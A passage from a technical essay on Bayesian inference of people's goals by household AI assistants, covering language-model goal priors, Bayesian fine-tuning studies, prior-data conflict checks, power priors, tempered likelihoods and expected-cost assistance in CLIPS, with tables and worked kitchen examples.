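| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
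| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

For GPT-4o, nearly all the improvement came from estimating the likelihoods for one hypothesis at a time. It multiplied them about as well as the code did, and the small difference in its favour could easily be chance. The weaker models could estimate likelihoods passably but could not multiply them. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and the task is small, with fixed routes, but the pattern makes sense. It is simple to judge what one person who likes Japanese food would do next, whereas a direct answer requires the same judgement for 20 imagined people at once.

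On the benchmark of people searching for objects at home, described earlier, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone. The gain was largest, from 2.7% to 80.4%, on questions where the person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. But LAIP got only 46.6% in one of the other three categories, so the decomposition does not remove every error in GPT-4's likelihood judgements.

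LAIP can also work without a fixed list of actions. In one example, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice and has watched her eat on four occasions. On three of them, circumstances such as illness or being in a very small town limited Alice's choice. LAIP generated six possible actions for each occasion and weighted them by how closely their text resembled what Alice did. It gave Thai and Indian food, two of her actual favourites, a combined probability of 37.1%, compared with 4.7% in the direct answer. The direct answer put 62.2% on hypotheses such as a love of comfort food, because it treated every meal as a free choice.

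All these results use a uniform prior, but Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham also repeated the first study with a prior from the language model. They requested the 20 hypotheses and a probability for each in the same prompt, which described the restaurants but not what the person did, so the evidence was not counted twice. They report the results only in a shaded chart without numbers, so readers can't measure what the prior added.

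### Teaching a model to update

Developers can also train a language model to update its beliefs better. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which flight the user chose. There are 624 equally common possible users, each with different preferences. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%.

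An exact Bayesian program scored 58% after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after one round and again after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the stronger models tested, ended at 51%, and human participants ended at 47% on a subset of the users. Neither asking Gemma to reason step by step nor using 30 rounds instead of five helped.

The researchers then fine-tuned three small models in two ways. "Oracle" teaching used conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. Bayesian teaching used conversations with the exact Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table shows Gemma's accuracy in percent. Gemma was not trained on the hotel and shopping tasks.

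| Gemma 2 9B | Flights, one round | Flights, five rounds | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Oracle teaching | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Bayesian teaching | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |

Bayesian teaching also beat oracle teaching for the Llama and Qwen models, probably because the evidence available in the first round is not enough to determine a user's choice. Oracle teaching trains a model on the correct choice even when the conversation does not explain it, whereas Bayesian teaching uses the Bayesian program's guesses, which the evidence supports at each point.

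The results with 500 real people as users bear more directly on goal priors. The untrained models did well from the first round but did not improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute the good start to people's predictable preferences, such as wanting cheaper flights. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Google Research's summary of the same work, describes untrained models as defaulting to the assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption fails for simulated users, who are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, but works fairly well for real people. An assistant can therefore look competent by using its prior alone, and a test with typical users will not reveal that it doesn't learn from individual users.

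With these real users, the Bayesian-taught models did better than the exact Bayesian program. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that language models cope better with inconsistent choices. However, their program started from a uniform prior and judged each set of preferences by whether it was compatible with the user's choice. A program with an informative prior and a softer likelihood, such as the Boltzmann rule, might have done as well as the models. Still, the comparison shows that exact arithmetic with poor inputs can do worse than an approximate update.

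### Beliefs, and what a model does with them

Explicit arithmetic can also come after the update. Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the user's preferences for features such as price and duration, then had a program calculate the best flight from those ratings. The language model still did the updating but no longer chose the flight. Before training, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% with direct recommendations to 48%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51% to 57%. After Bayesian teaching, it lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76% to 72% and Qwen's from 68% to 36%, so Qwen's stated ratings did not reflect what it had learned about users.

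The opposite failure occurred when the researchers gave the untrained Gemma the exact Bayesian beliefs in words. The recommendations a program calculated from Gemma's ratings then reached 62%, but Gemma's own stayed at 38%. Training Gemma only to state the right preferences produced a similar split, 79% for the calculated recommendations and 55% for its own, so knowing what a person wants and acting on it are separate skills for these models.

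*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what the teaching changes inside fine-tuned versions of Gemma from the same study. After five rounds, the Bayesian-taught model agreed with the exact program on 84% of recommendations, and the oracle-taught model on 69%. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the model's belief about the user from its internal activations, and used exact arithmetic to turn that belief into a recommendation. This raised agreement by only 2 points for the Bayesian-taught model and by 9 for the oracle-taught one.

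The Bayesian-taught model therefore uses its beliefs almost as well as a program would, and most of its remaining errors come from the beliefs themselves. The probe might also miss information that is spread across many parts of the network. Tsvilodub and colleagues also replaced part of each model's internal state with one typical of a user who, for example, strongly prefers low prices. The Bayesian-taught model's recommendations changed to match the new belief with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.52, close to chance, for the oracle-taught model.

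### Current reasoning models

These fine-tuned models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and do not reason at length before answering. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each problem gave a model 50 to 300 past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. In one prompt the model estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case, and in another it chose an action whose loss depended on that outcome.

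With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and the Gemini and Claude models with high reasoning made no errors that affected their decisions. With three or five features, errors appeared, mainly because the models' probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made large errors even on the easiest problems. Even when given the correct probability and asked only for the action, it chose an action inconsistent with that probability in 10 to 13% of cases.

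Some of the errors came from an assumption the models made about the data. In the benchmark, the outcome depends on how many features are present, but the errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the same kind of answers as if it depended on which features are present. A model that interprets a person's actions may likewise update correctly on assumptions about human behaviour that differ from the planner's, and a direct answer would not reveal those assumptions.

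The same study used reinforcement learning to train models on beliefs, on decisions or on both. Rewarding accurate beliefs did not necessarily improve decisions, and rewarding good decisions improved decisions but not beliefs. An assistant that fetches the right things may therefore still be poorly calibrated about the person's goals. However, the study's problems supply all the evidence as counts, so they do not test how a model combines its own expectations about people with what it sees them do.

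### The case for letting a strong model update by itself

There is a theoretical reason to expect some skill at updating. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, describes the argument. To predict the next word of a text well, a model has to work out what kind of text it is reading. Applied to goals, a good prediction of a person's next action is

P(next action | actions so far) = Σ P(next action | g) P(g | actions so far)

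where the sum runs over the goals. A model that predicts behaviour well must contain something like the posterior on the right-hand side, even if it has never produced one on request.

Explicit arithmetic can also introduce errors that a model reading the whole story would avoid. Suppose the person fills the kettle, puts it on its base and switches it on. If a programmer asks the language model about each action separately, it may give a likelihood ratio of 2.67 in favour of tea each time. Multiplying by all three ratios lowers the odds of pasta to tea from 4.67 to 0.25. But almost anyone who fills a kettle goes on to switch it on, whatever they want the water for. If the second and third actions each favour tea by only 1.1 to 1 once the first is known, the odds should be 1.45, so pasta is still more likely. Each likelihood must therefore be conditional on both the goal and the earlier actions.

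The explicit method also needs a list of goals and actions. Qiu and colleagues argue for training a model to update by itself because tasks such as shopping for real products are hard to specify that way. Asking the model directly also takes less computation, since it needs only one response per step. A strong model that reasons before answering would probably be good enough for many kitchen tasks, particularly if it considers what someone with each goal would have done.

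Developers can test such a model without knowing anyone's true goal. A consistent reasoner's probability for pasta now must equal the average of its probabilities after each thing the person might do next, weighted by how likely each is. In the kitchen example, the person fills the kettle first with probability 0.34, which lowers the probability of pasta to 0.62. Any other action raises it to 0.74. The weighted average is 0.70, the same as the prior. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, language models only partly pass tests of this kind, and the order of the examples in a prompt can change their predictions. Tsvilodub and colleagues, however, found that reordering the earlier rounds did not significantly change the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

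Even a model that passes gives the assistant only one number for each goal, with the prior and the evidence already combined. An assistant that keeps the prior separate can replace it with counts from this household, flatten it if it is overconfident, or discount it when the person's actions contradict it. For an assistant that will serve the same person for months, being able to adjust the prior is a stronger reason to use explicit arithmetic than accuracy on the first evening.

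A developer can combine the two methods. A strong model can reason about what a person with each goal would do next, given everything they have done so far, and the program can multiply the resulting likelihoods by a prior that it keeps separately. The developer can also ask the model directly for the probability of each goal on each recorded evening and compare the log scores. If the direct answers score better, the likelihoods are probably missing something that the model picks up from the whole story, such as the fact that the person was forced to take one of the actions.

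## When the prior should yield to contradicting actions

When an assistant keeps its prior separate, a developer can calculate how many contradicting actions it takes to overturn it. Suppose the prior odds favour goal A over goal B by K to 1. At each step the person has two options, and the one that costs d units less for someone who wants B costs d units more for someone who wants A. Under the Boltzmann rule, each choice of that option multiplies the odds in favour of B by

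(1 + exp(βd)) / (1 + exp(−βd)) = exp(βd)

After n such actions, the odds of A to B are K exp(−nβd). B becomes the more probable goal once

n > ln K / (βd)

With more than two options, the factor is approximately exp(βd), because the sums in the Boltzmann rule differ between the goals. Filling the kettle favoured tea over pasta by a factor of 2.67, close to the 2.72 that exp(βd) gives when β and d are both 1.

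### How many actions it takes

In the kitchen prior, pasta is 14 times as probable as feeding the cat. With d = 1, feeding the cat becomes the more probable goal after three actions that favour it if β is 1, and after six if β is 0.5. Suppose a more confident language model gives pasta 0.95 and feeding the cat a little under 0.01, so the odds are 99 to 1. The switch then takes five actions if β is 1 and ten if β is 0.5. The table also shows results for the two corrections from the section on calibration, which are tempering with T = 2 and mixing in 10% of a uniform prior over the four goals.

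| Prior | Odds of pasta to cat | Actions needed, β = 1 | Actions needed, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen prior | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Kitchen prior, tempered | 3.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Kitchen prior, mixed | 9.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Confident prior | 99 | 5 | 10 |
| Confident prior, tempered | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Confident prior, mixed | 26 | 4 | 7 |
| Pasta 0.95, cat 0 | infinite | never | never |
| Pasta 0.95, cat 0, mixed | 35 | 4 | 8 |

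Tempering divides ln K by T, so it reduces the number of contradicting actions needed to overturn the prior in the same proportion, but a goal with zero probability stays at zero. Mixing has little effect on moderate odds but caps extreme ones. With four goals and a 10% uniform share, the odds can never exceed 37 to 1, so four contradicting actions are always enough to overturn the prior at β = 1.

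These counts are minimums because they assume that every action favours the cat. At β = 1, a person who wants to feed the cat picks the option that favours it only 73% of the time, and each choice of the other option cancels one that favoured the cat. On average, the cat goal becomes more probable than the pasta goal after 6.5 actions. At β = 0.5, this takes an average of 24.5 actions, more than most evenings of cooking involve. A careless person therefore takes much longer to overturn a prior than the formula suggests, since each action is weaker evidence and more of the actions favour the wrong goal.

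Flattening the prior also makes mistakes more likely on evenings when the prior was right. If someone with β = 1 is cooking pasta and keeps making such choices, there is a 5% chance that the cat will at some point look more probable under the kitchen prior. Tempering the prior raises that chance to 14%, while mixing leaves it at 5% because the cat must still lead by three actions to overtake pasta.

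One action can lower a goal's odds as much as several others if it adds enough moves to the plan for that goal. In the Block Words example, someone who wanted to spell "pink" would have to take the "t" back off the "p". If that takes two extra moves, putting the "t" there lowers the odds of "pink" by a factor of about 7 at β = 1, the value that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted to people's guesses. Of the five temperatures they tried for the prior over words, 4 matched people best. At that temperature, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to 3.2 to 1, and two actions that each add one move overturn them instead of five. People's expectations in a word game seem to be much easier to overturn than raw word frequencies.

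### What a surprise can mean

The formula assumes that the list of goals, the planner and β are all correct, so surprising actions can only mean that the person has a goal with low prior probability. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) separates two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The data may be surprising under every hypothesis in the model, or there may be a prior-data conflict, where the prior gives little or no weight to hypotheses that explain the data well. The paper checks the model first, because checking the prior makes no sense if the model has failed.

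An assistant can check how probable a person's recent actions were under the listed goal that fits them best. If that probability is about as high as it usually is for a person's true goal, the actions conflict only with the prior. If it is much lower, something other than the prior is wrong.

| Cause | What the record looks like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The person has an improbable goal | Action after action fits one listed goal with a low prior | Keep updating |
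| The person made a mistake | One or two actions fit badly, the person undoes them, and the earlier goal fits again | Wait for another action before helping |
| The goal is not on the list | Several actions in a row fit no listed goal | Get new candidate goals, or ask |
| β is too high | On evenings with a known goal, detours are more common than predicted, whatever the goal | Lower β, or infer it along with the goal |
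| Actions repeat the same evidence | The assistant is very sure early in the evening and is wrong more often than its probabilities imply | Score each action given the earlier ones |

Suppose someone cooking pasta mistakenly takes out a tin of cat food instead of tomatoes. The planner might give this action a probability of 0.8 if the goal is feeding the cat and 0.001 if it is making pasta. That ratio of 800 is enough to overturn prior odds of 99 to 1 for pasta. When the person puts the tin back, the ratio reverses and the two actions roughly cancel. The wrong inference does harm only if the assistant opens the tin before the person puts it back.

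Some mistakes can't be undone, such as throwing away the last tea bag with its wrapper. SIPS allows for such failures, as in the gem maze. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should not treat a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it.

If the goal is missing from the list, as with the hot-water bottle, flattening the prior does not help, because it moves probability from pasta to tea, the table and the cat, which are also wrong.

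An incorrect β can be as harmful as a poor prior. If the assistant assumes β = 3 when the person's true value is 1, it treats each one-unit action as 20-to-1 evidence when it is worth only 2.7 to 1, so a single action overturns prior odds of 14 to 1. Someone cooking pasta would take such an action first on 27% of evenings. A developer can check β by measuring, on evenings with a known goal, how often the person picks the worse of two options one unit apart. The rate should be about 5% at β = 3 and 27% at β = 1.

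SIPS has planner settings instead of β, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it on paths from simulated players whose settings differed from the assumed ones. Three quarters of the way through a path in the gem maze, SIPS identified the goal 73% of the time when its assumed settings matched the players'. Accuracy fell to 53% when players gave up searching for a plan much sooner than assumed, and rose to 80% when they were perfectly efficient. In the block-stacking game, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when players judged their progress only by how many parts of the goal were still unmet. The researchers attribute some of the loss to how random the behaviour was, which would make inference hard for any method. All these tests used a uniform goal prior, so they don't show how a strong prior and a wrong planner interact.

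Repeated evidence, where several actions follow from one decision, is the hardest case to notice. Someone who fills a kettle and then switches it on is one example. Suppose the prior favours making pasta over feeding the cat by 99 to 1, the cat food is in a utility room six steps away, and each step towards it favours feeding the cat by a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying all six factors gives 403, which puts feeding the cat ahead by 4 to 1. But the person may have made only one decision, to go to the utility room. If that decision has probability 0.9 under feeding the cat and 0.05 under making pasta, the whole walk favours feeding the cat by only 18 to 1, and pasta should still be ahead by 5.5 to 1.

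SIPS avoids much of this problem because its simulated people keep to their plans. Once every remaining simulated person is walking to the utility room, further steps in that direction don't change the odds. A few actions can still be strong evidence, since they may match the plans for only one goal.

### Goals that behaviour can't tell apart

Sometimes two goals predict the same actions. A person making one cup of tea may want it for themselves or for a guest upstairs, and everything they do in the kitchen is equally probable under both goals. The cost difference d is zero, so no number of actions changes the odds. If the prior gives probability 0.9 to the tea being for the person and 0.1 to it being for the guest, the odds are still 9 to 1 when the tea is ready.

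If P(a|g) is the same for two goals, we also can't use the person's actions to test how the prior divides probability between them. The probability of the observed actions is the sum of P(a|g) P(g) over all goals, so it depends only on the two goals' combined prior. If the prior gives one of them 0.9 when it should give 0.2, and the other goal makes up the difference, no check based on the person's actions can detect the error.

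This matters more when the prior comes from a language model. In an earlier example, adding a few words to the description of the pasta goal lowered its prior from 0.70 to 0.16. Actions can correct such an error if the goals lead to different behaviour, but if the goals share all their actions, the wording of a description can determine which goal is inferred every evening.

Nearly identical goals are almost as bad in practice. With d = 0.1, β = 1 and prior odds of 9 to 1, it takes 22 consecutive actions favouring the less probable goal for it to overtake the other, and the person may leave the kitchen before then.

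If both goals call for the same help, the programmer can merge them. Otherwise the assistant needs evidence from outside the kitchen, such as where the person carries the cup or how they answer a question. Until it has that evidence, it should treat the 0.9 as an untested assumption, and a developer should not count such evenings as successful predictions.

### Checking the prior over many evenings

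Evans and Moshonov measure how surprising an observation is by adding up the probabilities, under the prior and the model together, of all outcomes no more probable than the one observed. A small total indicates that the prior and the observation conflict. In one of their examples, an event's expected probability under the prior is about 20%. The total is 0.74 if the event happens once in ten trials and 0.000117 if it happens nine times.

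Once the assistant knows the goal of a single evening, the outcome probabilities are the prior probabilities of the goals. Under the kitchen prior, the value is 0.05 for feeding the cat, 0.15 for setting the table, 0.30 for tea and 1 for pasta. One evening therefore cannot give a value below 0.05, but feeding the cat two evenings in a row gives 0.0025.

Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, apply the check to counts in several categories with a Dirichlet prior, the kind used earlier to treat the language model's probabilities as observations from imaginary evenings. Their prior is defined by its most probable set of frequencies and a strength τ. At τ = 0 every set of frequencies is equally probable, and the check never finds a conflict. When the check does find a conflict, they recommend a smaller τ.

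The next table applies this to the household that mostly feeds the cat, with two outcomes, feeding the cat and everything else. The prior's most probable frequency for feeding the cat is 0.05, and the person feeds it on seven of ten evenings.

| Strength of the prior, τ | Check value | Most probable frequency afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.59 |
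| 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the assistant would reduce τ from 20 to 5 and then to 2, where the conflict disappears.

Evans and Moshonov prefer collecting more data to weakening the prior, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. They consider simple changes to a prior hard to justify scientifically, although they accept replacing it with an uninformative one. They also suggest comparing the answer with the one from an uninformative prior, and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter. In the example, this difference is at most τ/(τ + n) after n evenings. With τ = 20, it is certain to be below 0.05 only after 380 evenings, so a household assistant can't simply wait for more data.

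When the prior conflicts with the data, small changes to the prior can also change inferences greatly, according to *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019). *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) adds that this holds even for the Bayesian methods least sensitive to the prior. In the kitchen, suppose the prior for the cat is set to 0.05 when it should be 0.035. After three actions that favour pasta, the error changes the probability of the cat, compared with pasta alone, by 0.001. After three that favour the cat, the error raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.59.

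The check for prior-data conflict can mislead if the planner, which supplies the likelihood, is wrong. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) warns that a carelessly designed check may confuse a bad prior with a bad likelihood. For an assistant, this means running the check on goals the person has confirmed, because goals inferred from actions already depend on the planner and β.

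*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) notes that checking the parts of a prior separately can show which one failed. In an example from Evans and Moshonov, the prior puts the mean of the measurements near 50, but the observed mean is near 0. The check value is 0.002 for the mean and 0.48 for the spread, so only the expected mean is wrong. An assistant could similarly check its prior over goals separately from its prior over β.

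### Power priors

Statisticians who combine old and new studies often need a prior that counts past data at less than full weight. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the power prior for this purpose in 2000. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which uses it to bring data from an earlier cancer trial into the analysis of a later one, gives the general form

π(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ π₀(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, D₀ the past data, L their likelihood, and π₀ the prior before seeing those data. The exponent a₀ ranges from 0, which ignores the past data, to 1, which gives them the same weight as new data.

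For an assistant, θ would be the frequencies of goals in one household, and D₀ could be 1,000 recorded evenings from other homes. Raising their likelihood to the power a₀ multiplies every count by a₀, so a₀ = 0.005 gives them the weight of five evenings. That weight is the pseudo-count k from the section on calibration, so a₀ = k/1,000. A language model's prior has no corresponding number of evenings, so the developer has to choose k directly.

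*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites a proof that this form is the best compromise, in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, between ignoring the past data and pooling them fully. The proof does not settle how to choose a₀. One option is to give a₀ its own prior and update it on the data, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this never results in complete pooling, even if the two datasets agree, though it can result in complete discounting.

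*ANPP* (2024) cites the related result that, with enough data, the learned a₀ converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all. No household exactly matches the average of a thousand others, so a learned a₀ would eventually discard the other households' evenings. That does little harm if the household has by then provided hundreds of evenings of its own. It is more of a problem in large pooled datasets, where the method can discount past data more than desired, according to simulations cited in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*.

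*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) describes the choice of a₀ as an open question that adaptive methods only partly solve. It derives a value of 1 when the old data are fully compatible with the new, but the learned a₀ can't reach 1. For household goals, the earlier method of choosing k by how well it predicts later evenings is simpler.

### Tempered likelihoods

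Discounting the prior is the wrong remedy when the planner is at fault. If the planner exaggerates how strongly actions favour one goal over another, the assistant should weaken the evidence instead, by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(g | a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(g) Π P(aₜ|g)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the assistant never updates its prior. The number of actions needed to overturn a prior becomes ln K / (ηβd). At β = 1, the cat goal overtakes the pasta goal after seven actions when η = 0.4, compared with three when η = 1.

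Tempering the prior reduces the number of actions needed to overturn it, whereas tempering the likelihood increases that number, so the diagnosis has to come first. Applying both, with η = 1/T, leaves the number unchanged and only makes the assistant less certain about the goal.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* why Bayesian updating can fail when the model is wrong. They generated data from a flat line, with about half the points exactly on the line and the rest scattered around it. Their model contained the right line but assumed that all points were equally noisy. As the data grew, Bayesian inference put most of its probability on increasingly complicated curves and predicted poorly. In one run with 100 points, a version that raised the likelihood to a power η of about 0.4 predicted very well.

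The usual Bayesian method, which favours the value of η that makes the observed data most probable, did not work. It tended to pick values close to 1 because it relies on the same faulty model. Grünwald and van Ommen's alternative, SafeBayes, tries several values of η. For each one, it predicts each item of data from the ones before it, then averages the log losses of the individual hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, instead of taking the log loss of their average prediction.

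Suppose pasta and the cat each have a probability of 0.5, and the next action has a probability of 0.9 under pasta and 0.1 under the cat. The average prediction is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, while the average of the separate losses is 1.20. SafeBayes uses the second loss, so it penalises values of η that leave the probability divided between goals that predict different actions. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the probability is divided in this way when the model is wrong in a harmful way.

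A developer could run the same procedure on recorded evenings without knowing the person's goals, because it scores only predictions of actions. Nobody appears to have tried it for goal inference. Grünwald and van Ommen's data points were independent, unlike successive actions in a kitchen, and they say further study is needed to learn whether real data cause the same failure. If a developer can find the actual fault, such as a β that is too high or a walk counted as six decisions, fixing it is better than tempering. Lowering β has much the same effect as lowering η, but it keeps each goal's action probabilities summing to one.

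### Minimum probabilities and new goals

Giving every goal a minimum probability prevents the "never" in the first table, and the formula can help set that minimum. For the assistant to be able to reverse its judgement within n actions, the favourite's prior odds over any other goal must stay below exp(nβd). For four actions at β = 1 the limit is 55 to 1, so every goal must have at least about 2% of the favourite's probability. At β = 0.5, which describes a more careless person, the limit is 7 to 1 and every goal must have at least about 14%. With 20 goals, the favourite's prior could then be at most 0.28, because the other 19 would take up the rest. A minimum this high removes most of the prior's potential influence.

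The remaining remedy is to ask the language model for new goals after a surprising action. SIPS has a similar step, which replaces some of its goals with others close to the current situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured SIPS's accuracy without this step, so their results don't show how much it helps.

Adding a new goal after a surprising action is risky because a language model can nearly always suggest one that explains the action. Taking the new goal's prior from the probability reserved for "something else" limits this risk. If that prior is 0.01 and β = 1, the new goal overtakes pasta at 0.70 only after five actions that each favor it by one unit, so a single slip would not be enough.

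### Whether a discounted prior is still a prior

One objection to weakening the prior is that it should state what the assistant expected before the evidence, and it constrains nothing if a programmer weakens it whenever the evidence disagrees. Evans and Moshonov report a version of this view, in which a prior that reflects someone's real beliefs needs no check because a conflict would not necessarily lead them to abandon it. They reply that knowing about the conflict is still informative, especially when other people will rely on the result. An assistant's user relies on the result in this way, and there is less reason to exempt a language model's probabilities from checking than an expert's considered beliefs.

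The objection is strong against careless discounting. Suppose the kitchen prior is exactly right and the assistant weakens it after any evening with a check value of 0.05 or less. The person feeds the cat on one evening in twenty, which is rare enough to trigger the weakening, so the assistant has a 79% chance of weakening a correct prior within 30 evenings.

One reply is to choose the weaker priors in advance. In *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning*, the analyst has a hierarchy of priors, each weaker than the last, and moves up it until the conflict disappears. The argument is that the final prior doesn't, strictly speaking, depend on the data. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) also treats the hierarchy as part of the analysis to be prepared before anyone sees the data. This only partly answers the objection, because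 the data still determine how far up the analyst goes, and a loose threshold would discard good priors just as often.

Within a single evening, the assistant doesn't need to discount a sound prior, because under Bayes' rule contradicting actions already outweigh it at the rate the formula gives. Across evenings, the mixture of the language model's prior and a uniform one, described earlier, allows for the possibility that the language model is wrong. An evening of feeding the cat multiplies the odds in favour of the language model's prior by 0.2, and an evening of pasta multiplies them by 2.8. Two pasta evenings are enough to make up for one surprise, so the language model's prior keeps losing weight only if such surprises are common.

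## Choosing how to help while the goal is still uncertain

After the person fills the kettle in the earlier example, the assistant gives pasta a probability of 0.62 and tea 0.36. Whether it should fetch a pan or a cup depends on these probabilities, but also on how much effort each would save if the guess is right and how much trouble it would cause if the guess is wrong.

### The help with the lowest expected cost

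CLIPS picks the help that costs least on average over the goals. For each thing r that the assistant could do now, it calculates

cost(r) = Σ P(g | evidence) Q(r, g)

Q(r, g) is the total cost of reaching g if the assistant does r now and both players then follow the best plan for g. The planner already computes these costs to infer the goal, so the choice takes little extra work. (CLIPS also sums over the possible policies for each goal.)

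The next table applies the rule to the kitchen example, with invented costs. The last two goals, setting the table and feeding the cat, share the remaining 0.02.

| Help | Cost if pasta (0.62) | Cost if tea (0.36) | Cost if another goal (0.02) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the pan | 5 | 12 | 9 | 7.60 |
| Fetch a cup | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7.46 |
| Clear the worktop | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.66 |

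Clearing the worktop is nearly as good as fetching the pan if the person wants pasta, and does little harm if they want tea. An assistant that helped only with the most probable goal would fetch the pan, at an expected cost of 7.60.

Goal sampling is an alternative rule. The assistant draws one goal at random from the posterior and follows the best plan for it. In this example it would fetch the pan 62% of the time and a cup 36% of the time, at an average cost of 7.51. It would almost never clear the worktop, because it considers only one goal at a time.

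To save planning time, CLIPS ignores hypotheses with a posterior weight below 0.02. This could be risky with a goal prior from a language model, since a low prior could make CLIPS ignore a goal even when the wrong help would be very harmful to someone who has that goal.

### How much time the help saved

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how long a simulated person took to reach the goal with each kind of assistant, and how much effort the person's own actions took. The table gives both relative to CLIPS. The literal assistants carry out the instruction without considering the goal. When several keys fit the instruction, the "efficient" assistant satisfies it with the least effort and the "naive" assistant picks a key at random.

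| Assistant | Gems: time to goal | Gems: person's cost | VirtualHome: time to goal | VirtualHome: person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| Actions only | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Literal, efficient | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.54 |
| Literal, naive | 1.54 | 1.52 | – | – |

In the gem game, reaching the goal therefore took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long with the baselines as with CLIPS. VirtualHome has only one literal assistant because ambiguous instructions there did not lead to plans of different lengths.

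The comparison with the literal assistants is somewhat unfair because they stopped helping once they had carried out the instruction, leaving the person to do the remaining work alone, while CLIPS kept helping. The versions of CLIPS that used only words or only actions also kept helping, so comparing CLIPS with them gives better evidence that inferring the goal well saves time.

### Expected cost compared with goal sampling

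The results above come from offline assistance, in which CLIPS stops updating its beliefs after the person's first actions and instructions. In an appendix, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested goal sampling and online assistance, in which CLIPS keeps updating its beliefs as the person acts. Precision here is the share of the assistant's choices, such as which keys to pick up, that were right.

| Inference and rule | Gems: precision | Gems: time to goal | VirtualHome: precision | VirtualHome: time to goal |
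|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, expected cost, offline | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| CLIPS, expected cost, online | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| CLIPS, goal sampling | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Actions only, expected cost, offline | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| Actions only, expected cost, online | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Actions only, goal sampling | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.46 | 1.61 |

With the full CLIPS inference, goal sampling was less precise and slower than the expected-cost rule in both domains. The clearest reason appears in a problem called safe assistance. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigns the highest probability to the blue gem as the goal, but the green gem is also possible. Door 2 is the most efficient choice for the blue gem, but unlocking it makes the green gem unreachable. Door 3 leads to both gems. The expected-cost rule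 unlocks Door 3, while goal sampling unlocks Door 2 in 66% of runs.

Goal sampling did better in one gem problem, where the person's inefficient actions led CLIPS to infer the wrong goal. The expected-cost rule gave the wrong help every time, while sampling sometimes drew the true goal and helped correctly. A bad goal prior could cause the same failure. But sampling is a weak remedy, because it draws the true goal only with the probability that the mistaken posterior gives it. Online updating seems to work better, since it raised precision in the gem game to 1.00, with no failed problems.

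Continuing to watch helped most when the assistant started with little evidence. When it saw only actions, online updating cut the time to reach a gem from 1.68 to 1.15. In VirtualHome, full CLIPS was slower online than offline on average because, in one problem, the robot and the simulated person kept responding to each other without making progress.

### Why the expected-cost rule never asks

CLIPS cannot ask questions, and adding them to its possible actions would not be enough. Q(r, g) assumes that both players follow the best plan for g from the next step on, as if the goal will be known by then. Under this assumption, the answer to a question has no value. This shortcut is called the QMDP approximation because it takes its Q values from a Markov decision process (MDP) in which the goal is known.

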